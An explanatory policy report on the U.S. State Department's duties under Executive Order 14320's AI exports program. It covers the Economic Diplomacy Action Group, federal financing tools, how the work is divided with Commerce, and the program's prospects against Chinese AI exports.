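# The U.S. State Department's role in the American AI Exports Program

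## What does Executive Order 14320 ask of the State Department?

The American AI Exports Program helps American companies sell artificial intelligence abroad in complete packages, from chips and data centres to finished applications. President Donald Trump created it on 23 July 2025 through Executive Order 14320, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). The Department of Commerce runs the program and chooses the packages, while the Secretary of State chairs the group of agencies that arranges federal finance for them. The Secretary is also responsible for the government's strategy for exporting American AI.

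Trump issued the order alongside a broader White House plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, whose three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. The first item under the third pillar is exporting American AI to allies and partners. The Biden administration had instead relied heavily on restricting exports of advanced chips, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on security policy. That approach culminated in the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, a proposed set of worldwide rules on access to computing power that angered allies. Trump rescinded the framework and announced large AI deals with Gulf states. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the AI policy research institute IAPS, describes the order as an attempt to turn those deals into a general method.

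The order's stated aims are to spread American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models" worldwide and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, which it does not name. Companies can sell the technologies, but persuading other governments to adopt American standards and governance models is diplomatic work, which partly explains why the order involves the State Department.

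Since autumn 2026 the government has called the program the "American SI Exports Program". On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that official documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The same day, an official in State's bureau for international organisations emailed staff to change every reference, according to *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (Lee, 2026). An executive order later that month extended the change to all agencies, and by 2 October Commerce had relabelled the program on the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) page. A State cable then applied the new wording to the department's emails, speeches, websites and job titles but left legal language unchanged, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*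 (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still writing "AI".

### What companies must offer, and who chooses

Companies apply to the program as a consortium, a group that jointly offers one package. The package has to be "full-stack", meaning that it must cover five layers:

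1. Computer hardware for AI, such as chips and servers, together with data storage, cloud services and networking. The consortium must describe how much of this comes from American factories.
2. Data pipelines and labelling systems, the software that gathers data and tags it so that a model can learn from it.
3. AI models and systems.
4. Measures to keep those models and systems secure, including against cyberattack.
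5. Applications for particular uses, for example in education, healthcare or agriculture.

According to IAPS, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has explained why the order insists on complete packages. He said foreign governments, especially in the Global South, often struggle to navigate the American industry's many separate products, while Chinese companies sell turnkey packages that are easy to understand. IAPS considered the fifth layer an awkward requirement because companies seldom build AI infrastructure for a fixed list of applications. It also found it unclear whether a buyer could later use the computing capacity for other purposes.

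A proposal must also identify target countries or regional blocs, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal support the consortium wants. It must comply with American export controls, which ban some technology exports and require licences for others, so a consortium accepted into the program must still obtain any licences it needs.

Section 3 of the order gives the decisions to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary had 90 days to establish the program, in consultation with State and the White House science office, and then had to issue a public call for proposals. The Secretary must consult State, Defense, Energy and the science office when choosing among the proposals. Each selected proposal becomes a priority AI export package, with priority access to federal support. Commerce had selected 33 consortia by November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins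 the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). State can advise at this stage, but the text contains no procedure for State to veto or add a package.

### The Economic Diplomacy Action Group

The order first gives the State Department its own authority in section 4, through the Economic Diplomacy Action Group (EDAG), an interagency group that coordinates federal financing for priority packages. The Secretary of State chairs the group in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the US Trade Representative.

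Congress provided for the group before the program existed, in the Championing American Business Through Diplomacy Act of 2019. The relevant section, now in the U.S. Code as *Whole-of-government coordination and consultation to support United States economic and business interests*, gave the Secretary of State "primary responsibility" for coordinating the government's support for American business abroad. It also told the president to set up the EDAG, with the Secretary of State as chair and the Trade Representative and the Secretary of Commerce as vice-chairs. The same act made promoting American commercial interests a principal duty of every ambassador, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Economic and Commercial Diplomacy* (2022).

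Congress set no deadline for creating the group, and President Joe Biden established it four and a half years later, in a memorandum dated 21 June 2024. The White House's *Establishment of the Economic Diplomacy Action Group* (2024) let the heads of eight agencies appoint members, who had to be senior officials with decision-making authority. The eight included State, Commerce, Treasury and two federal lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation. Trump's order gave the Small Business Administration and the White House science office the same power to appoint members.

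The Economic Diplomacy Action Group, which is central to State's role in the program, first met on 15 July 2026, 51 weeks after Trump signed the order. Officials may well have coordinated informally before then. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who as a senator had co-sponsored legislation behind the 2019 act, chaired the meeting. A State official named "American leadership in AI" among the group's priorities, according to ANI's *Rubio leads first meeting of Economic Diplomacy Action Group*.

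The order also gives the EDAG work that Congress did not clearly design it to do. The 2019 act requires the group to write a joint plan for "capacity building and technical assistance programs", and much of the act's language concerns trade with developing countries. Under the order, the group arranges loans and insurance for one industry, in both rich and poor markets.

### State's six duties

Section 4(c) makes the Secretary of State responsible for six further tasks, in consultation with the EDAG. Only one, aligning resources, is tied to the priority packages that Commerce selects. The other five concern American AI exports or the American AI industry in general, so State's formal responsibilities extend beyond the program.

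State's broadest task is to develop and carry out a single federal strategy for exporting American AI technologies and standards. The strategy could rank target countries and decide which agency approaches which ministry, so that a foreign government does not get one offer from the embassy and another from a lender. Because it covers standards, the strategy goes beyond sales. Under the Action Plan, State and Commerce are to argue for American values in the forums that draw up technical protocols and certification criteria, according to the law firm K&L Gates in *The White House Unveils Aggressive AI Export Strategy* (National Law Review, 2025). The order gave Commerce 90 days to set up the program but set no deadline for State's strategy.

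State must also align technical, financial and diplomatic resources so that priority packages reach buyers sooner. If a consortium wanted to sell a data centre and hospital software to Kenya, for example, the ambassador might press the health ministry for a decision while one agency paid for a study of the power supply and another offered a loan. State would coordinate the three efforts. Embassies already do this for other industries through Deal Teams, which are working groups of officials from several agencies. GAO counted these teams in 179 countries in 2021. State officials told GAO that the team in Taiwan, with help from Commerce, had secured a $4.5 billion power plant contract for General Electric. GAO could not check State's wider record because State had set no target for 10 of its 16 measures of commercial work.

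State must also coordinate American participation in multilateral initiatives and partnerships with single countries on AI deployment or export promotion. An agreement with one government to build data centres would clearly fit this description. Pax Silica, a coalition of countries that State began in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, fits less clearly. In August 2026 State launched a program under that name to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The program supports trade in the inputs to AI more than sales of finished packages.

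The fourth item on the list involves other countries' domestic policy. State is to support partner countries in fostering "pro-innovation regulatory, data, and infrastructure environments" that suit American AI systems. For example, if a country has a data localisation law, which requires companies to store or process data inside its borders, American officials might help its government draft an exception that lets hospitals use an American cloud service. They might also help it plan a stronger electricity grid, which would raise few objections. IAPS expected privacy and foreign-investment rules to be among the obstacles that State would try to remove. The order gives no guidance on what State should do when a partner wants stricter rules, including AI safety rules, than American companies would like.

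State also has the related task of analyzing market access, which means identifying foreign rules that put American products at a disadvantage. These include technical barriers to trade, which are product requirements that outside suppliers find hard to meet. For instance, a government might accept security certificates only from its own laboratories. State would estimate how much business American companies lose as a result, and the Trade Representative could then raise the matter in trade talks.

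The State Department's last duty is domestic, which is unusual for a foreign ministry. It must work with the Small Business Administration's Office of Investment and Innovation to steer investment towards small American companies that develop AI or manufacture equipment for it. For example, a small company that makes cooling systems for servers might raise capital this way and then supply a consortium.

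### The financing tools

Section 4(d) requires EDAG members to use the federal tools available to them to support priority packages, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". It lists the tools by statute without naming the agencies, but the statutes correspond to three agencies.

| Tool | How it works | Agency | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loans and loan guarantees | The agency lends to a foreign buyer of American goods, or promises to repay a private bank if the buyer defaults | Export-Import Bank | 12 U.S.C. 635 |
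| Equity investment, co-financing, credit guarantees and political risk insurance | The agency buys a share in a project, lends alongside private investors or guarantees their loans, or compensates investors for losses from events such as expropriation or war | Development Finance Corporation | 22 U.S.C. 9621 |
| Technical assistance and feasibility studies | The agency pays for expert advice, or for a study of whether a project can work, before anyone commits to building it | Trade and Development Agency | 22 U.S.C. 2421(b) |

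A single project, such as a data centre abroad, could draw on all three. The Trade and Development Agency might pay for the initial study, the Export-Import Bank might finance the purchase of American servers, and the Development Finance Corporation might insure the owners against seizure by a later government.

The sums are large for public lenders but modest for the AI industry. By IAPS's figures, the Export-Import Bank had $34.1 billion in loans outstanding in 2025 against a limit of $135 billion, which left about $100 billion. The Development Finance Corporation had a limit of $60 billion, with $11 billion still available. These limits cover every industry the two agencies serve. IAPS judged that even if both agencies put all their spare capacity into AI, the total financing available to American companies would not rise by much, though a partial loan could still persuade an exporter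 to do something it otherwise would not. Congress can also raise the limits.

The order directs members of the EDAG to deploy these tools, including feasibility studies, but leaves unclear whether the Trade and Development Agency, one of the three agencies the group is meant to coordinate, is a member. The agency is not among the members that Congress suggested in 2019 or the two agencies that Trump added, and Biden's memorandum does not name it. The president can appoint other members, and the Action Plan separately calls on the agency to help with the deals, so it could still contribute.

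### The limits of State's authority

The order provides no new money. Its duties are "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the only expense it assigns is the cost of publishing the order, which Commerce must pay. State therefore has to write the strategy and staff the six duties from its existing budget unless Congress adds to it.

The Secretary of State chairs the EDAG but does not command its member agencies. Section 5 leaves intact the authority that each agency and its head hold by law. The Secretary can convene the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation and urge them to support a package, but they decide whether to lend or insure.

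Finally, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If Commerce selects a consortium but the loan or the embassy's help never arrives, the consortium cannot sue under the order. It can only complain to the agencies concerned or to Congress.

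## How have State and Commerce divided the work?

The Commerce Department has kept control of most of the American AI Exports Program. It takes the applications, chooses the packages, and leads promotion abroad through the Foreign Commercial Service, its corps of trade officers. The State Department's diplomats do much of the work overseas, because the Foreign Commercial Service has staff at only about a third of American diplomatic posts.

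| Step | Who is responsible | What State does |
|---|---|---|
| Application and completeness check | Commerce's National AI Center | No set role |
| Review and selection | The Secretary of Commerce | Advises, along with Defense, Energy and the White House science office |
| Offer to foreign buyers | Commerce's Foreign Commercial Service | Supports the offer, and does the work where the service has no office |
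| Export licence, if the package needs one | Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security | May advise on which countries need extra licences |
| Federal finance | The Export-Import Bank, the Development Finance Corporation and the Trade and Development Agency | Chairs the EDAG |

### From the launch to the first selections

Commerce launched the program on 21 October 2025, 90 days after Trump signed the order and on the last day it allowed. Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* describes plans for a website and a team of export staff. Companies had to wait more than five months to apply. Commerce took applications from 1 April to 30 June 2026, as the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) announced. This first round was for pre-set consortia, which have a standing full-stack offer and do not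 need a particular buyer in mind.

Commerce received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, who heads the Foreign Commercial Service, told Congress that this was "probably three times" the number officials had estimated internally, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Former officials, however, told Politico that there were far fewer than expected. Fogel's remark implies an estimate of about 26, but outsiders cannot check an internal forecast. The total is also a poor measure of how many companies took part, because one company can lead or join several consortia.

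On 16 November Commerce named the first 33 consortia. Only 19 companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). The list could grow, since Commerce set no limit on the number of packages and lets unsuccessful applicants revise and resubmit their proposals.

The selections came later than Commerce had planned. Commerce intended to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and decide within 60 calendar days after that, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A complete proposal that arrived on the last day should have had an answer by about 19 September. Commerce announced its choices eight weeks later, and a company that applied at the start of April might have waited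 more than seven months. However, the timetable was not binding. The 60 days also began only once Commerce considered a proposal complete, so requests for missing information may explain part of the delay. Commerce may also have told some applicants before it published the list.

Commerce set 30 November as the opening date for a second route, for on-demand consortia. These form around a particular deal and need to supply only the layers it requires. This relaxes the order's emphasis on complete packages. A buyer that already knows what it wants is less likely to need the simple, all-in-one offer that Kratsios had in mind.

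### What a package must contain

Suppose an American cloud company wants to sell hospital software in Indonesia, along with a data centre to run it. It recruits a chip supplier, a model developer, a security firm and a software maker, and applies as the "anchor member", the lead company that deals with Commerce on the group's behalf. Under the International Trade Administration's call for proposals, the anchor must be an American company with no foreign parent and with experience selling abroad. In each of the five layers, the company that supplies the most by value must join the consortium, but smaller suppliers don't have to.

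The ownership rules vary by layer:

- **Hardware.** Commerce presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51% of the value of its hardware comes from manufacturing in the United States. This could be a hard test to meet, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips. A package that falls short can still win selection, and one that passes can still lose.
- **Models.** Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model. The rule is looser for an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An American company can qualify by deploying, securing and supporting an open-weight model that a foreign company developed.
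- **Data, security and applications.** The companies that supply these layers can be foreign, but not from a "country of concern", a category in American law that includes China.

The consortium in the example could therefore build its hospital software on a French open-weight model, as long as an American company ran and supported it, but it could not use a Chinese model, even on American servers. The call also bars companies from countries of concern as members, subcontractors or local partners. The consortium is to disclose any hardware products that such companies supply, and Commerce then judges whether a Chinese component matters.

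Commerce can make an exception for a "National Champion Enterprise", a foreign company that provides the models or the largest share of the hardware. The exception applies only to packages for that company's home country. An Indonesian developer could supply the model for the Indonesian hospitals, but the consortium could not use the exception to offer the same package to Malaysia. Commerce must consult State and the other advising agencies before it grants an exception. State's knowledge of local politics might be especially useful, since an embassy may know whether a government would refuse a package without a domestic model.

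### How Commerce chooses, and what selection brings

Commerce decides whether each eligible proposal would serve the national interest, without scoring proposals or ranking them against each other. It considers the aims of Trump's order, national security and the package's cybersecurity, and can weigh these factors differently from case to case. A proposal is generally stronger if American officials could influence a buyer who is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. The hypothetical consortium would therefore help its case by identifying a Chinese competitor for the hospital contract. This criterion is relevant to the complaint in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) that the government should not use the program to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

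State's influence over these choices is hard to measure. Commerce consults State and the other agencies during its review "as appropriate to the issues presented", so it can decide how much to ask. The call does not require Commerce to publish their advice or explain why it overruled them. State might have blocked several packages in private or had no effect at all.

A successful package joins what Commerce calls a "menu" of offers for foreign buyers. One of the first came from Salesforce, a business software company. According to Stan, it runs on Salesforce's own cloud system and combines data management tools, in-house and outside AI models, and a platform for AI agents.

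A selected consortium receives one or more of four benefits: introductions to foreign officials and advocacy on its behalf, promotion at government events, priority review of its export licence applications, and referrals to federal lenders. Selection is closer to a government endorsement than to a contract, because Commerce guarantees neither a licence nor a loan, and American officials remain free to back a rival consortium or a company outside the program.

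### From the menu to a foreign buyer

Commerce's Foreign Commercial Service takes the packages abroad. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026), Bill Huizenga called the service "the lead agency" for the program around the world. In the example, a Commerce trade officer might arrange for the consortium to meet Indonesia's health ministry, while the American ambassador raised the project with the minister. Where Commerce had no officer, one of State's economic officers would probably do the trade officer's job too.

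Advanced chips may then need an export licence, and the rules changed days after Commerce named the consortia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule scheduled for publication on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Commerce considers chips sent to these countries unusually likely to be diverted elsewhere. Chips for American companies that meet certain reporting conditions are exempt from the new requirement. The American cloud company could therefore avoid it if it owned the data centre in Indonesia, but an Indonesian owner would need a licence. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so Commerce could extend the list without asking State.

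It is unclear whether the EDAG has helped finance a package since it first met in July 2026. By early December, less than three weeks had passed since Commerce named the consortia, and public lenders usually take much longer than that to approve a large project. The Export-Import Bank also has its own initiative, ExportAI, so some support for AI exports may come from outside the group. It is also unclear whether State has finished the national export strategy.

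### State's own channels

State has meanwhile developed other ways to promote American AI. On 19 February 2026 it began a pilot "concierge" service that works through its roughly 270 posts abroad. Under Secretary Jacob Helberg, State's senior economic official, described the service to the House Foreign Affairs Committee later that month. According to Citizen Portal's automated summary of the hearing, he said it would advise members of Pax Silica, State's supply-chain coalition, on adopting American technology.

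In principle, the concierge service complements Commerce's work. Commerce set up its National AI Center as the main entry point for American companies that want to export, according to the International Trade Administration's *National AI Center*. The concierge service helps foreign governments that want to buy. The two overlap at the embassy, where State's concierge and a Commerce officer with the menu could each approach the same ministry about American AI. Helberg presented the exports program as a shared effort involving the White House, Commerce and the Export-Import Bank, but his description leaves unclear which official should approach the ministry first.

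Pax Silica's work has also moved closer to the program's. In November 2026 the United States signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Alsaidi, 2026, *U.S., nine partners sign deal to secure AI technology supply chains*). The declaration set up five working groups. Most deal with supply chains and security, but one concerns adopting advanced AI in important industries, which is close to what the exports program is meant to sell.

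These partnerships depend on Commerce's decisions. Singapore signed State's declaration in the same month that Commerce's new chip rule put it among the five countries with a higher risk of diversion. The two policies are compatible, since Pax Silica also aims to coordinate export controls, but Singapore's officials might reasonably question the value of their membership. In the same month, Commerce agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars of advanced chips to Qatar, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The deal may not belong to the exports program, but it shows that Commerce makes large AI agreements with foreign governments itself, even though Trump's order assigns State to coordinate American participation in such partnerships.

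### Too few officers, and unclear responsibilities

Two House subcommittees examined this division of labour on 14 July 2026, when they questioned Fogel and Caleb Orr, the assistant secretary of state for economic, energy and business affairs. Young Kim, who chairs the subcommittee on East Asia and the Pacific, said that the Foreign Commercial Service had only about 200 staff and that, where it was absent, the work often fell to State economic officers without dedicated training. She said this resulted in "gaps, unclear responsibilities, and missed opportunities for U.S. companies" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *East Asia and the Pacific Subcommittee Chairwoman Kim Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026).

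If State has about 270 posts, a third of them is 90, which leaves the Foreign Commercial Service with an average of roughly two people at each. Those officers promote every American industry, not only AI. Fogel replied that the service's offices covered about 95% of the world's economic output, IANS reported. That is a good defence if the aim is to reach the largest markets, but a weaker one for this program, because the countries the service misses must mostly be small or poor, like many of the buyers for whom Kratsios wanted a simple offer. In many of those countries, the program will depend on State's diplomats.

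Commerce leads in markets where it has officers, while State gives broader diplomatic support everywhere, according to a summary of the hearing in Govly's *More Bang for the Buck* (2026). This working rule is sensible, but it is less helpful for a deal that needs both a trade officer's knowledge of procurement and an ambassador's access to ministers, as a large data centre usually would.

Neither department's results show which of them is better at the work. Orr told the subcommittees that State had contributed to more than $515 billion in commercial gains for American companies since 20 January 2025. Commerce reported $428 billion in deals for 2025. In October its Advocacy Center, which helps American companies win foreign government contracts, claimed $383 billion since Trump's inauguration, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383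 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026). These totals cover all industries, so none of them is evidence about AI exports. Adding them together would also be a mistake, because they cover different periods and probably overlap. An ambassador and a trade officer who both helped with an aircraft sale, for example, could each count its full value.

State has begun to prepare its diplomats for a larger commercial role. It announced changes to its commercial diplomacy in April 2026. By July it had plans to retrain economic officers and had launched what Kim called a "commercial diplomacy enterprise" to support American businesses. Kim wants Congress to make such changes permanent. In May she introduced the Boost American Business Act, which would train State's officers for the commercial work they already do where Commerce is absent and create a commercial specialisation within the Foreign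 Service. Kim said the bill would not duplicate the Foreign Commercial Service or displace its staff.

At a hearing in April 2026, members of Congress and witnesses debated the larger question of whether the Foreign Commercial Service should stay in Commerce, according to Govly's *Helping American Businesses Win Abroad* (2026). State ran the government's commercial work abroad until 1980, when President Jimmy Carter's reorganisation moved it to Commerce. Moving the service back to State would put everyone who sells the packages at an embassy under one department, but it would separate them from the Commerce officials who choose the packages and license the chips. It would not by itself add any officers. Kim's bill would do more for posts without a trade officer, but it would leave the two departments to work out who leads where both are present.

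## Does the program help the United States compete with China?

The American AI Exports Program could help the United States compete with China, but Commerce named the first consortia only in November 2026, so there are few results to judge. The program can probably help most with data centres and cloud services, because American companies can supply far more advanced chips than Chinese companies can, and customers find it expensive to change supplier once they have built around one. The United States is in a weaker position in AI models, because Chinese developers give away capable ones and customers can switch quickly. In either market, foreign governments have to trust the United States to keep supplying what it sells, and winning that trust is largely the State Department's job.

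### The case for selling early

The main argument for the program is that early sales last. It has four steps:

1. A country that adopts one supplier's AI builds data centres, writes software and trains workers to suit it.
2. Changing supplier would mean paying for much of this again, so the country tends to stay.
3. A supplier with many users attracts more developers, whose tools make its products more useful and bring in more users.
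4. The supplier earns money for further research, while its home government gains influence over technical standards and the power to cut off an adversary.

Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) made most of this argument in *The Other AI Race*, two days before Trump signed the order. The third step is central to *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded. The institute's main example is CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. So many AI tools depend on CUDA that a rival has to offer more than a good chip. The institute also cites mobile phones, where the European GSM standard beat the American CDMA standard because more companies supported it. That example supports the argument, but it should also worry American officials, because CDMA lost even though it was technically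 better.

For similar reasons, the administration's Action Plan calls for American systems, hardware and standards to spread worldwide. Even Winter-Levy and Tawil, who criticise the program's design, consider its strategic logic sound. They fear a repeat of 5G, in which Chinese equipment became embedded in networks across the developing world.

How hard it is to switch suppliers depends on what a country has bought. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American telephone networks, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). Approved costs later reached $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished after six years. By contrast, engineers can move a Chinese AI model to American chips in days, and Sharma thinks a ministry could retrain its system on an American model within months. The argument for selling early is therefore strong for data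 centres but, for now, weak for models.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has released a model in a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on their hardware the day it was released in spring 2026. If engineers abroad build enough tools around DeepSeek's models and Chinese chips, switching away from them will become more expensive.

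### What China offers

China's most successful AI export is its models, many of them open-weight. The most recent figures on their use come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models. In the week to 22 November 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and they handled 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. The other three were American and handled 19 trillion. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026).

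These figures measure the volume of text on one platform. They leave out developers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and organisations that run a downloaded model on their own computers. They also count cheap and expensive tokens equally, and the pattern for spending is different. 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of spending in software implementation, the category where OpenRouter's customers spend most. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%.

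Governments matter more to the program than individual developers. CNAS researchers have counted 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Fifty of them involve language models, and of the 40 that disclose their method, 23 build at least partly on an existing open-weight model. Singapore's national model, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen. However, Sharma describes Southeast Asia's main regional models as a deliberate mixture of Chinese and American ones, so adopting a Chinese model does not mean siding with China.

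China also competes on price and financing. Lu and Winter-Levy reported in 2025 that Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia typically charged 20 to 40% less than American ones. Chinese state banks generally lend for digital infrastructure without demanding economic or political reforms. The America First Policy Institute puts spending under China's Belt and Road Initiative at more than $1 trillion between 2013 and 2023, but that figure covers all kinds of infrastructure, not just AI. The institute also cites a study that found the share of Chinese embassies' announcements about AI cooperation rose from 2% in 2022 to over 10% in 2025. The study counted announcements, not completed deals, but American diplomats can expect more Chinese competition.

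China's main weakness is its supply of chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites estimates that China made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, too few for its own needs. The institute expected American companies to produce about 11 million. The gap in computing power is probably even wider, because the Chinese chips are generally less capable.

A small customer may not notice this shortage. Chinese companies sell "all-in-one" machines that combine chips, software and an open-weight model. Most buyers are in China, but Huawei and iFlytek advertise one such product in nearly 70 other countries. A ministry could buy such a machine to run an assistant for its clerks, but a government that wants a large data centre would struggle to find enough Chinese chips.

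### Would the deals have happened anyway?

The program helps only if it leads to sales that companies would not otherwise have made, which economists call additionality. Winter-Levy and Tawil fear that most of the deals credited to it will be ones that were already likely. The first project officials marketed under the program was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally where American companies already had customers. Chavez (2026) raises a similar concern about India in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*. American cloud companies are already expanding there, so an official channel could add paperwork and turn ordinary business into a political matter.

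Supporters can reply that government finance does create exports. The America First Policy Institute cites research finding that each dollar of Export-Import Bank investment causes $4.50 in additional exports. This evidence is relevant because it estimates the effect of the support rather than just adding up the deals that received it. But the estimate is not specific to AI. The largest American cloud companies, such as Microsoft, were expected to invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026, so a federal loan is less likely to change their plans than those of a small exporter or a poor buyer.

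Winter-Levy and Tawil want Commerce to ask each company what is blocking its deal and how the government could remove the obstacle. They also want it to focus on large "swing states", countries that have not sided with either the United States or China. IFP names Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia as examples. Commerce partly addresses this concern by preferring deals that face a Chinese competitor, but it named no priority countries in its call for proposals.

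Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge that this approach is risky because the deals that most need government help are also the most likely to fail commercially. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya in May 2024, with strong support from the American and Kenyan governments. By September 2025 construction had reportedly not begun, partly because there were too few customers.

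Diplomats can help most by doing what a company cannot do for itself. A cloud company can usually raise its own money to build in Brazil, but it may not be able to get two ministries to agree on whether hospitals can use a foreign cloud service. If an embassy can settle that, its help is more likely than a loan to achieve something that would not have happened otherwise.

### Will buyers accept dependence on the United States?

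Many governments want AI sovereignty, the ability to develop, run and govern AI on their own terms. Chavez counted about 40 government-backed projects of this kind in 2024, and the latest total is more than three times that. Many of these governments want to rely less on the United States in particular, which makes it harder to sell them a complete American package.

The administration answers that American technology can provide sovereignty. Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri, in CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), quote its view that "real AI sovereignty means owning and using best in class technology". In Chavez's narrower interpretation of the offer, the customer would decide how to configure and use the system, but the chips, the most advanced models and much of the cloud service would remain under American control.

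That may be enough for some countries. Others worry that the American government could cut off their access or obtain their data. The CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even data stored abroad. France switched its national health data from Microsoft's cloud to a French provider after years of controversy over possible American access.

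Chavez, CNAS and IFP propose several remedies:

| Buyer's concern | Proposed remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The provider or a foreign government could read sensitive data | Confidential computing, which hides data even from the cloud provider while a model processes it (CNAS, IFP) | It costs more and does not prevent a cut-off |
| Data would leave the country | Data centres inside the country (IFP) | Without a backup abroad, an attack or fire could destroy the data |
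| Access could end in a political dispute | Clear limits on suspending service, and a right to move to another supplier (Chavez) | The American government would lose some discretion |
| The country would depend on one company's model | American open-weight models (CNAS) | The developer has less control over misuse and may earn less |
| Local companies would have no role | Local partners in the consortium (CNAS) | American companies would share the work and revenue |

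CNAS gives an example of the risk of keeping all data at home. Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and the country's rules on where companies could store data limited the use of backups abroad. An American diplomat could cite this case to suggest that a ministry keep its most sensitive data at home and back up the rest abroad.

The remedies also show a conflict in the case for the program, because making it harder for customers to leave gives the United States more influence but also gives customers more to fear. IFP prefers American-operated cloud services partly because the operator can revoke access if necessary, while Chavez wants assurances against disruption. The open-weight models that CNAS recommends best address the customer's concern, since no American official can switch off a model that runs on the customer's own machines. These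 models would be easier to sell, but customers could also leave more easily.

However, complete independence is unrealistic for almost any country. India, for example, funds its own language models but relies on American chips. A diplomat would therefore probably achieve more by asking which services a government insists on controlling than by arguing over what sovereignty means.

### Can buyers rely on continued access?

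The fear of a cut-off became much more concrete on 12 June 2026, when Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bureau cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the order was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 1 July.

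In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kerry (2026) argues that the order undercut the government's own sales effort. Kerry says the United States cannot sell the world its full range of AI while refusing foreigners the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for tech sovereignty, called the order "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry was acting secretary of commerce in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance sent European customers looking for alternatives. Their distrust lasted even after the government reformed its practices.

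Competitors used the order in their marketing. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the order and promised access without borders. Japan's Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser describe these releases as responses to the order, but no company could have developed such a model in a day, so the order could have affected only the timing and the sales pitch.

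It is unclear how much business American companies lost. In November, Chinese models led American ones on OpenRouter for the thirtieth consecutive week, so the lead began around the start of May, about six weeks before the order. The order therefore did not create the lead, though it might have prolonged it. Weekly figures from developers would also not show a more serious effect, such as a health ministry rejecting an American supplier for a ten-year contract.

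There is a reasonable defence of the order. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose such controls, accept that a model with strong hacking abilities could help an attacker if its safeguards failed. Chinese supply may not be dependable either. By July, Beijing was considering controls on its own models, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). In October it proposed restricting 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported. These technologies include top-ranked foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build other products on, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

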